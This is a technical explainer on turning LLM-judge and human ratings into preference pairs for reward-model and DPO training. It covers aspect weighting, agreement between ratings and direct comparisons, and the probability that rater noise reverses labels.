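s(A) = w(5 + 4) + (0.5 − w)(5 + 4) = 4.5,

s(C) = w(5 + 5) + (0.5 − w)(3 + 3) = 3 + 4w.

A scores 4.5 for every w, because its ratings add up to 9 on each pair of aspects. C's score rises with w and exceeds A's when w is above 0.375, so that instruction-following and helpfulness together carry more than three quarters of the total weight. B scores 5 − 2w and D scores 3 − 2w.

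| w | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | B |
| 0.25 (equal weights) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | A and B |
| 0.30 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 | A |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.1 | C |

Three of the four responses can rank first, depending on how much weight a developer gives usefulness relative to accuracy. The threshold rule is applied correctly to the same ratings in every row.

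D is last in every row because every other response is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least two. In such a pair, the same response wins under any positive weights and any spacing of the scale, so the order of the ratings is enough to determine the winner. This is true of the three pairs that include D, out of six in the example. The winners of the other three depend on the weights, and therefore on whose priorities the developer adopts.

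Weighting aspects equally is still a choice, because the result depends on how someone divided quality into aspects. Two of UltraFeedback's aspects, truthfulness and honesty, concern whether a reader can trust the response, and together they get half the weight. If UltraFeedback had merged them into one aspect and averaged the resulting three, C would score 4.33 instead of 4.0, level with B and just behind A.

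Developers also set weights when they leave an aspect out. To make pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averaged every aspect except verbosity, which gave verbosity a weight of zero.

### Would everyone order the pair alike?

People often disagree about which response is better. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge each of 400 pairs as a win, a loss or a tie. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of pairs, compared with the third expected from random answers. GPT-4 agreed with individual students about 60% of the time and with their majority verdict 69% of the time. Some of these disagreements were between a tie and a win, which is milder than picking opposite winners. Still, a label meant to represent everyone's preference often contradicts some people's preferences.

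*Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs and concluded that the labels reflect one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality. Its two general-purpose reward models, one of which was not trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, while its safety scorer agreed with 45.2%.

The safety scorer agreed with 226 of the 500 labels, while a coin toss would agree with about 250. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence that the scorer tends to disagree with the labels, and much stronger evidence that it doesn't tend to agree with them.

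The labels may fail to follow the safety scores simply because UltraFeedback's prompts don't target safety. A question about vitamin D supplements, for example, offers little for a safety scorer to measure. If two answers are equally safe, the difference in their safety scores is mostly noise, so we would expect the labels to agree with the scores near 50% of the time. The study shows that the labels don't track this measure of safety, but it doesn't show that they reward unsafe answers. A better test would use only pairs in which one answer is clearly less safe, and have people check those pairs.

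The figures for the general-purpose models are also open to interpretation, because those models make mistakes of their own. Suppose that each pair has a true order, that the labels are right with probability a and the scorer with probability b, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the scorer were perfect, 73% agreement would mean that 73% of the labels were right. If the scorer were right only 80% of the time, and its errors were independent of the errors in the labels, the same agreement would mean that about 88% of the labels were right. The errors probably aren't independent, though. For example, a shared bias toward long answers would raise the agreement without making the scorer or the labels more accurate.

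It is also hard to choose a value for b. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) re-tested ten reward models, found systematic failures, and ranked the models quite differently from the usual benchmarks. If people with different priorities would order a pair differently, there is no single true order for a to measure.

In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a reward model agreed with about 75% of the UltraFeedback labels, close to the figures above. The researchers then removed the pairs on which the reward model and the labels disagreed, in UltraFeedback and other datasets, and trained Llama and Qwen models with DPO on the rest. The models improved on almost all benchmarks, which suggests that many of the disputed labels were wrong or at least unhelpful. However, the benchmarks may reward the same things as the reward model, in which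 case removing the pairs would raise scores even if their labels expressed a reasonable minority view.

### Training on averages and on overall scores

Despite the doubts about averaging, training on averaged aspect ratings has so far worked slightly better than training on one overall score, which leaves the weighting to the judge. UltraRM's scores matched human preferences slightly more often when it was trained on aspect averages. Notus, also trained on averages, did about as well as or slightly better than Zephyr, which was trained on overall scores.

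Ivison and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had not yet been trained on preferences, on 60,908 pairs from Argilla's version of UltraFeedback. They did one run with pairs based on the overall scores and another with pairs based on the aspect averages.

| Benchmark category | Before DPO | Overall scores | Aspect averages |
|---|---|---|---|
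| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

The averages led by 0.7 points overall. They gained about two points in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following and lost a little elsewhere. The truthfulness result is easier to trust than the one for Notus, because this version of the data left out the TruthfulQA prompts. The table has only one result for each kind of score, so the 0.7-point lead could be chance, but it is in the same direction as in the earlier comparisons.

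Ivison and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in HelpSteer. Its 9,270 pairs, also made from averaged ratings, gave an average score of 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons about 17 times as large. They conclude that ratings of separate aspects generally work better than overall judgements alone.

That doesn't mean equal weights or equal steps are correct. An average of four ratings can be better than one overall score simply because some of the errors cancel. GPT-4 also produced the two kinds of score by different procedures, so they differ in more than the weighting. To test the weights, researchers would have to vary only the weights and train a model on each version.

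### Sorting pairs by aspect

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, avoid combining the aspects when they prepare the data. They start from the Hugging Face version of UltraFeedback, in which the overall score picked the winner, and keep the 43,080 pairs that have complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen response and no more than 6,000 tokens. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's rating from the chosen response's rating on every aspect. They assign the pair to the aspect with the largest positive difference, and discard it if no difference is positive.

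This leaves 37,663 pairs. In the other 5,417, or about one in eight, GPT-4 gave the chosen response a higher overall score but did not rate it higher on any aspect.

The filter doesn't remove every conflict between aspects. If the overall score chose C over A, the gaps would be 0 on instruction-following, −2 on truthfulness, −1 on honesty and +1 on helpfulness. The pair would stay in the data, as an example of helpfulness. (A shorter description in the paper mentions removing pairs in which the chosen response has a lower value score, which sounds stricter, but the step-by-step account requires only one positive gap.)

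Kim and Lee then train a separate adapter, a small set of additional model weights, on the pairs for each aspect. Their loss gives a pair more weight when its gap on that aspect is large, and when that gap is larger than the average gap on the other aspects. For C over A, the gap on helpfulness is 1 and the average of the other three is −1, a difference of 2, which triples the pair's weight at their settings. A pair with the same gap on all four aspects gets no such increase. So a pair whose conflicting ratings would nearly cancel out in an average gets extra weight in training the adapter for one aspect. Finally, they merge the four adapters and train the result briefly on all the pairs.

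With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 49.0 on five benchmarks, and ordinary DPO on the same pairs averaged 42.3. Much of that difference comes from other parts of the method, but two variations test more directly whether separating the aspects helps. Assigning pairs to aspects at random lowered the average to 45.3, and training one adapter instead of four lowered it to 46.0. A single verdict per pair apparently discards information a model can use.

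The method doesn't discard everything, because the aspects have a lot in common. Kim and Lee compared the directions in which each aspect's pairs would first push the model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The developer still has to choose the weights, but only later, when merging the adapters.

### The case for the rule

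If each pair must have a single preferred response, the threshold rule gives the fewest expected errors of any method that uses only the scores, as long as the higher-rated response is more likely to win. For example, in the Bradley-Terry model at temperature 1, a response rated 4 beats one rated 3 with probability 0.73. The threshold label would disagree with a fresh comparison 27% of the time, while a label drawn at random with the same 0.73 probability would disagree 39% of the time.

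The rule also assumes less about the scale than a comparison model does. If a judge's scores are some unknown increasing function of the true qualities, the order of any two responses stays the same, and so does the label. For example, if the ratings 1 to 5 are replaced with their squares, a 4 still beats a 3. But the gap between 4 and 3 grows from 1 to 7, while the gap between 2 and 1 grows from 1 to 3, so σ(d/T) gives the two pairs equal probabilities before the change and different ones after it. Getting probabilities from ratings therefore requires an assumption about the spacing of the scale.

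This protection applies only to rescaling the final score. Rescaling the aspect ratings before averaging them can change the winner, as it did for E and F. The protection also disappears if the developer sets a minimum gap, because a gap of 1 means something different when the scale changes.

The rule takes one subtraction per pair, with no temperature to estimate and no further queries to the judge. Anyone who applies it to the same ratings gets the same labels. Argilla could find the faulty scores in UltraFeedback because its staff could trace each label back to the ratings behind it.

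The rule is usually right when the gap is large, because differences in weights or spacing are less likely to reverse the pair and judges are more consistent on it. Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two outcomes differ by the gap in quality, so a reversed verdict on a close pair barely changes how well a ranking fits the data. Their results support this. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, a judge's consistency on distant pairs had a 0.90 correlation with how well its ranking matched the human one. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

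This reassurance applies to rankings built from many comparisons of the same texts, where errors on close pairs can average out. A preference dataset often has only one pair per prompt, and the standard losses treat close pairs the same as distant ones.

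## Do converted ratings agree with direct comparisons?

One way to test the threshold rule is to have judges both rate and compare the same responses, convert the ratings into winners, and count how often these match the winners of the direct comparisons. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2023 and found a match in only about 40% of pairs.

### Separate ratings and comparisons

The researchers took about 5,200 instructions from three public collections and had Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, write five responses to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each response from 1 to 7 without seeing the others and, in separate queries, compared the responses two at a time. The researchers prompted it to pick one of the two, with no option for a tie, and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed after they swapped the order.

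They also hired 26 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen people rated the 1,000 responses and the other 13 compared the pairs. The comparison form did include a tie option, marked "use sparingly". The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item, using the majority verdict for comparisons and the rounded average for ratings.

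The table shows the share of all pairs with each combination of results, for about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 500 judged by people.

| Converted ratings favour | Comparison favours | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Response 1 | Response 1 | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| Response 2 | Response 2 | 6.9% | 14.2% |
| Neither | Response 1 | 14.7% | 12.4% |
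| Neither | Response 2 | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 | Neither | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| Response 2 | Neither | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Response 1 | Response 2 | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 | Response 1 | 4.4% | 6.4% |

Ratings and comparisons agree in the first three rows, which add up to 42.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo (27.7 + 7.4 + 6.9) and 40.6% for people (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2). Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two methods contradict each other about 60% of the time.

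### Ties and reversals

"Contradict" is a strong word for most of these cases, because one method gave a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 49.1% of the pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45.0% of those judged by people. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 8.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs (4.5% + 4.4%) and 14.2% of people's.

If we look only at pairs where both methods name a winner, agreement is higher:

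GPT-3.5-Turbo: (7.4 + 6.9) / (7.4 + 4.5 + 4.4 + 6.9) = 14.3 / 23.2 ≈ 62%

People: (13.1 + 14.2) / (13.1 + 7.8 + 6.4 + 14.2) = 27.3 / 41.5 ≈ 66%

That's still not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The result looks less dramatic with the ties removed, but the converted ratings still don't look reliable.

The threshold rule gives no label to pairs with equal ratings, so agreement on the remaining pairs matters most. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings would label 42.6% of pairs. Its own comparisons of those pairs match the label in about a third of cases, are ties in nearly half, and reverse the label in the remaining fifth. People's ratings would label 59% of pairs, and the comparisons match 46% of those labels and reverse 24%.

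The comparisons aren't fully reliable either. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict depended on the order of the responses in 47.1% of pairs, so no set of ratings could consistently match its verdicts. Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agreed with each other's comparisons by checking one person's verdict against the majority of three others. They gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring people's results in the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%.

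People's ratings matched other people's comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table combines three people on both sides, which should remove some noise. Even so, much of the 60% disagreement would probably have appeared if everyone had made comparisons.

Some of the disagreement seems to arise because rating and comparing are different tasks, as one of the paper's examples illustrates. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on its length and on how often to mention two characters. Neither response followed the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred response 2, and one of them said it turned the task into a riddle while response 1 was boring. The people who rated the responses separately gave response 1 a 4 and response 2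 a 2, mainly because response 2 broke more of the rules. People who saw one response at a time checked it against the instruction, while those who saw both also noticed which was more interesting.

### Picking the best of 64

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether ratings or comparisons trained a better reward model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People compared the selected responses with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

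When people compared responses, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Responses picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those picked by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%, about twice the improvement over a random response. This advantage disappeared when people rated the responses instead, with a gain over a random response of 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the model trained on comparisons.

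The reward model trained on ratings learned to predict the scores themselves, so this experiment doesn't test conversion. An appendix describes one that does, in which the researchers converted the ratings into pairs, trained a smaller reward model on them with the usual pairwise loss, and trained a second one on the direct comparisons.

| Evaluation method | Trained on comparisons | Trained on converted ratings |
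|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 45.0% |
| Ratings | 42.0% | 46.0% |

Again, each kind of data did better when the evaluation used the same kind of judgement. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so neither difference in the table is convincing on its own. But the same pattern appears in several of the paper's experiments, including one that fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected responses.

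This makes it hard to say which data is better. The 45.1% result favours comparisons only if comparison is the right way to measure quality, which the experiment was partly meant to test. A reward model trained on comparisons may learn what makes a response look good beside another one, which would help it in a comparison-based evaluation whether or not users benefit. Conversion also produced a much smaller dataset because more than half of the pairs were tied, a practical disadvantage unrelated to label quality.

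### The same annotators doing both

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a much closer match. NVIDIA, where most of them worked, had already released HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other aspects. The same annotators then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

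Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers coded each verdict from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no 0. They kept the three most similar verdicts for each pair and discarded the pair if these were more than 2 points apart, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the researchers would keep −1, 2 and 3 and discard the pair because these span 4 points. They rounded the average of the three verdicts to a whole number and also left out the 22% with a rounded average of 0, such as a pair with verdicts of −1, −1 and 1, leaving 7,118 pairs.

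They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Verdicts included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| Three most similar, without wide spreads | 0.843 |
| Also without averages of 0 | 0.878 |

Much of this improvement comes from the selection itself, since keeping the three most similar verdicts out of five would raise agreement even if the annotators were guessing. The figure of 0.489, which is only moderate, is a better guide to how much a new annotator would agree with the existing ones.

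The gap between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the direct preference. When annotators had a strong preference, the scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. When they had a slight preference, the most common gap was 1 point (58.0%).

Agreement was weaker for ties. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the combined verdicts favoured one response. Equal scores occurred in about 27% of pairs, so about 12% of all pairs had a winner in the direct comparisons but would be discarded by the threshold rule. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the scores differed but the combined verdicts gave no winner. In total, about 20% of pairs were tied under one method but not the other, compared with 45% to 49% in the earlier study.

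The 45.5% that Wang and colleagues cite is weak evidence for their view that comparisons can separate responses that share a rating, though the view may be true. If annotators saw no difference between two responses and, having no tie option, called one slightly better at random, three annotators would all pick the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree. Because the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts, all these cases would count as consistent preferences. A share of 45.5% could therefore arise without any real difference between the responses.

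The paper also reports that, in early experiments, converted ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry reward models. The researchers suggest that people have different expectations when they score responses one by one than when they compare them. In conference slides, Wang and colleagues write more bluntly that "retrofitting" ratings into preferences "is not sufficient". Neither document gives results for the converted data, so we can't tell how large the disadvantage was or whether it came from wrong labels or from losing the tied pairs. When the researchers trained each kind of reward model on data collected for it, the two performed about equally well.

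### Why the two studies differ

The correlation of 0.90 treats near misses as partial agreement. A 1-point gap in scores fits well with a verdict of "slightly better", and a tie fits almost as well with a slight preference. The 42% and 40.6% count only exact matches among three outcomes. HelpSteer2-Preference would show lower agreement by that measure, but still well above 42%.

The HelpSteer2 annotators also saw both responses while rating them, and compared them straight afterwards. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to say that the 3 is better. The high correlation may therefore come partly from annotators staying consistent with the ratings they just gave, rather than only from ratings and comparisons measuring the same quality. Bansal and colleagues used different people for the two tasks, so every difference in taste between the groups counted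 as a disagreement between methods.

Another of their experiments suggests that seeing the responses together affects the ratings. They collected new ratings with both responses shown side by side and converted them into winners. These winners differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, although both sets of ratings used the same scale. Either the context changes the ratings considerably or the ratings are very noisy, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

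GPT-4 saw the responses together when it gave UltraFeedback's aspect ratings, but it gave the overall scores one response at a time. If seeing the responses together helps, pairs made from the aspect ratings should agree better with direct comparisons than pairs made from the overall scores.

The judges differed in quality too. NVIDIA used a professional annotation company, and its researchers removed outlying judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a cheap model even in 2023, and it gave most responses a 5 or a 6, which explains many of its ties. A better judge helps, but perhaps not by much. In a small test by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed in 50% of cases, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

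Averaging can reduce noise, but rounding the average creates ties. If three people's ratings average 4.67 for one response and 5.33 for another, both round to 5, and the threshold rule can't pick a preferred response.

The similarity of the responses probably has the most effect on whether converted ratings agree with direct comparisons. All the responses in the earlier study came from Alpaca-7B, so they were often about equally good. When GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and direct comparisons both produced a winner, the ratings were 1.22 points apart on average if the winners matched and 1.12 if they didn't. For people, the average gaps were 1.58 and 1.28.

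Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the effect of similarity more directly, with newer judges. They collected two sets of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question in each set. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. Thirteen judges scored each answer twice and compared every pair in both orders. The table shows the results for four of the judges. "Match" is the share of pairs in which the answer with the higher average score also won the comparison, and "order changes" is the share in which swapping the answers changed the verdict.

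| Judge | Match, easy | Match, hard | Order changes, easy | Order changes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% | 27.9% | 46.4% |

On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat's ratings matched its comparisons only about as often as GPT-3.5-Turbo's had two years earlier. The low figures presumably include many tied scores, since random scores without ties would still agree with the comparisons half the time.

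Unstable comparisons explain only part of the mismatch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons were the most stable of the four, yet its scores matched them least often on the hard set, so the scores must have caused much of the mismatch. People also struggled with these answers. When Feng and colleagues showed the same pair in opposite orders to different graduate students, the students' verdicts conflicted in 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

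With responses from a wide range of models, agreement is usually higher. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons conflicted in 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, counting a tie in one and a winner in the other as a conflict. Switching from a 5-point to a 100-point scale reduced GPT-4o's conflict rate to 24.0%, and also using the expected rating, as ActiveUltraFeedback does, reduced it to 22.6%. Finer ratings remove some false ties, but most of the conflicts remain.

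These results fit Brocai and Becker's argument that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people are both caused by pairs that are close in quality. This is a problem for recent datasets built from strong models, because when all the responses are good, ratings and comparisons will often disagree about which is best.

### Which one is right when they disagree?

Agreement alone doesn't show which method to trust. For that, researchers need some outside measure of quality.

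Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both by scoring the responses and by comparing them directly, then checked the results against reference scores that came with the responses. Although GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values.

| Method | Ties | Agreement with reference, ties excluded | Agreement, ties counted as half |
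|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although the reference scores favoured one. When comparing the responses directly, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. So it could often identify the better response in pairs that the threshold rule would have discarded as ties.

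The comparisons were 66.3% accurate when the reference scores were close, which is where they were most needed, and 94.1% accurate when the scores were far apart. In a stricter test that chose the best of four responses and tracked the compute used, full comparisons did worse than scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. Landesberg also acknowledges that the reference scores are only a stand-in for quality.

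The same study shows that validating ratings across all prompts before converting them can overstate how well they order the responses to a single prompt. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all responses, but only 0.27 within a single prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge can raise its overall correlation by recognising those prompts, even if it can't tell which response to a given prompt is better. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, did much better on a sample of 500 prompts, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts.

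Comparisons also have a weakness, because they can produce a winner when there isn't one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. They asked four open models to judge only how well the responses followed the instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Ratings produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparisons did so in only 2% to 7%.

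In another test, they took the losing response from an existing pair and rewrote it to sound more confident, long-winded or flattering. This changed the winner in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of converted ratings, which suggests that ratings are harder to influence with style. This may be partly because the rating scale is coarse, though. If a small difference in quality doesn't change the rating, a small difference in style often won't either.

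*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also found that judges can choose consistently between responses they rate almost equally. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of good responses, repeating every comparison and every rating 50 times. On a 10-point scale, the average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges gave their more frequent verdict on each pair about 86% of the time. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that forcing a choice exaggerates very small differences.

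The experiment doesn't quite establish that. The statistical test compared the two sides' overall scores across all the questions, and these could be equal even if each pair had a clear winner. An average of 50 ratings can also reveal a small but real difference that a single rating would miss, so a judge that reliably prefers one response by a fifth of a point may be right every time.

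## How often does rater noise reverse a label?

A judge may give the same response a 4 one time and a 3 the next. When errors like this put the worse of two responses ahead, the threshold rule records the wrong winner. How often that happens depends on how large the errors are compared with the real difference between the responses.

### The flip probability

Suppose each response y has a true quality q(y), measured on the judge's scale, and a rating is this quality plus a random error:

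s(y) = q(y) + ε(y).

Assume that the errors average zero, follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation e, and are independent from one response to the next. Let y be the better response, and let d now stand for the true gap, q(y) − q(z), instead of the gap in scores. Then

s(y) − s(z) = d + ε(y) − ε(z).

The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. Its variance is e² + e² = 2e², so its standard deviation is e√2. The label flips when this difference falls below −d, which happens with probability

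P(flip) = Φ(−d / (e√2)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2) is about 0.02.

If e = 0.5, then e√2 is about 0.71. With a true gap d of 0.25, the flip probability is Φ(−0.35), or about 36%. With a true gap of 1, it is Φ(−1.41), or about 8%. The flip probability depends only on the ratio of d to e, so a finer scale doesn't help if the errors grow in proportion to the gaps.

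To get a flip rate for a whole dataset, we also need to know how much the responses to a prompt differ in quality. If their true qualities are Gaussian too, with standard deviation t, the share of reversed labels among randomly chosen pairs is

arctan(e/t) / π.

Rater noise reverses 15% of labels if the errors are half as large as the quality differences, 25% if the two are equal, and 35% if the errors are twice as large. A developer who replaces a mixed pool of models with uniformly strong ones reduces the quality differences, and so gets more reversed labels from the same judge.

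### Threshold labels as draws from the Thurstone model

The scores fully determine the label under the threshold rule. But the scores are partly random, so the label for two responses of given true quality is also random, and y wins with probability Φ(d / (e√2)).

This is the Thurstone model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 for human comparisons. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) explains that the model assumes each object produces a sensation on a continuous scale and people prefer the object with the larger sensation. The mathematics is the same when a noisy rating replaces the sensation and the threshold rule replaces the preference. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) uses the same derivation to simulate users who judge options imperfectly.

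If a judge rated y and z afresh a hundred times, with e = 0.5 and a true gap of 1, about 92 of the resulting records would have y as the chosen response and 8 would have z. The threshold rule can therefore produce contradictory records, but only if the judge rates the same two responses more than once. Most datasets have only one pair of ratings for each pair of responses, which amounts to one draw from the Thurstone model, and they don't show which draws reversed the true order.

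If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, so y wins with probability σ(d/T), where T is the scale of the errors. The temperature in the Bradley-Terry rule can therefore be interpreted as the amount of rater error. An error standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to T = 0.39, which gives flip probabilities of 34% and 7% at gaps of 0.25 and 1. According to *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018), the choice between the two models makes very little practical difference. However, they diverge for large gaps. At a gap of 2, the flip probability is 0.2% with Gaussian errors and 0.6% with Gumbel errors.

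A developer can't estimate d and e separately from comparisons alone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), which derives both models from annotators' errors, notes that constants of this kind can be absorbed into the quality values. But with ratings, the developer can measure e directly by rating the same response several times.

Unlike independent comparisons, labels made from ratings also share errors. If a response is rated too high, that error affects every pair that includes it. If x, y and z are equally good and x has beaten y, the chance that x also beats z is two thirds, because x's rating is probably on the high side. With separate comparisons, the chance would be one half, and the three results would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Six pairs made from four ratings therefore contain less information than six independent comparisons would.

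### Repeating, averaging and rounding

The table shows how some changes to the rating procedure affect the flip probability. In each case, a single rating has an error of e = 0.5.

| Procedure | True gap 0.25 | True gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per response | 36% | 8% |
| Average of 4 independent ratings | 24% | 0.2% |
| Average of 16 independent ratings | 8% | below 0.1% |
| Average of 4 aspects, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 33% | 4% |
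| Responses rated together, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 31% | 2% |

Averaging n independent ratings of each response divides e by √n. With 16 ratings per response, noise is as likely to reverse the label for a gap of 0.25 as it is for a gap of 1 with one rating per response.

Averaging aspects helps less if the same mistake affects several of them. For instance, a judge impressed by a confident tone may raise the ratings for both truthfulness and helpfulness. With k aspects and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the error of the average is e√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k], so averaging doesn't reduce the error when ρ = 1.

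Researchers who study human raters call this the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in 12 language models that graded Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Once essay quality was accounted for, the remaining variation in the five scores had an average correlation of 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. In a follow-up test with six cheaper judges, scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. With four aspects and e = 0.5, that reduction would lower the flip probability at a gap of 0.25 from 31% to only 28%.

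Correlation between the errors in the two *responses'* scores has the opposite effect. If the judge is temporarily lenient and adds half a point to both, the half point cancels when the rule subtracts one score from the other. With correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is e√(2(1 − ρ)), which shrinks as ρ grows. UltraFeedback's aspect ratings should benefit from this, because Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the four responses together.

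When each response has a single score, rounding can create ties but can't reverse the order, because the higher score never rounds to a lower number than the other score does. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 4 and 3.75, and the judge rounds to whole numbers. With e = 0.5, the rule gives the right label 36% of the time, the wrong label 16% of the time, and no label 48% of the time. Among the labeled pairs, 30% are wrong, slightly better than the 36% without rounding.

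Rounding the aspect scores before averaging them can reverse a label even when the judge makes no random errors. If one response deserves 3.4 on all four aspects and another deserves 3.6, 3.6, 3.0 and 3.0, the first has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.3. After rounding, the first gets four 3s and an average of 3.0, while the second gets two 4s and two 3s and an average of 3.5.

### Why the top-rated response is usually overrated

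Many recipes use the highest-rated of several responses as the chosen one. A response can come first because it is good, because rater noise raised its score, or both, so on average its true quality is lower than its score.

Suppose a prompt has four responses whose true qualities average 3.5 with a standard deviation of t = 0.5, and the rating error is also 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. The largest of four Gaussian draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages

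3.5 + 1.03 × 0.71 = 4.23.

Only the fraction t² / (t² + e²) of the excess over 3.5 reflects real quality. That fraction is one half here, so the true quality of the top-rated response averages 3.86, and its score is 0.36 too high on average. With 30 responses instead of four, the top score averages 4.94 and the true quality 4.22. The larger pool supplies a better response but doubles the average overstatement to 0.72.

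*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the same formula for AI systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. Economists know the problem from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

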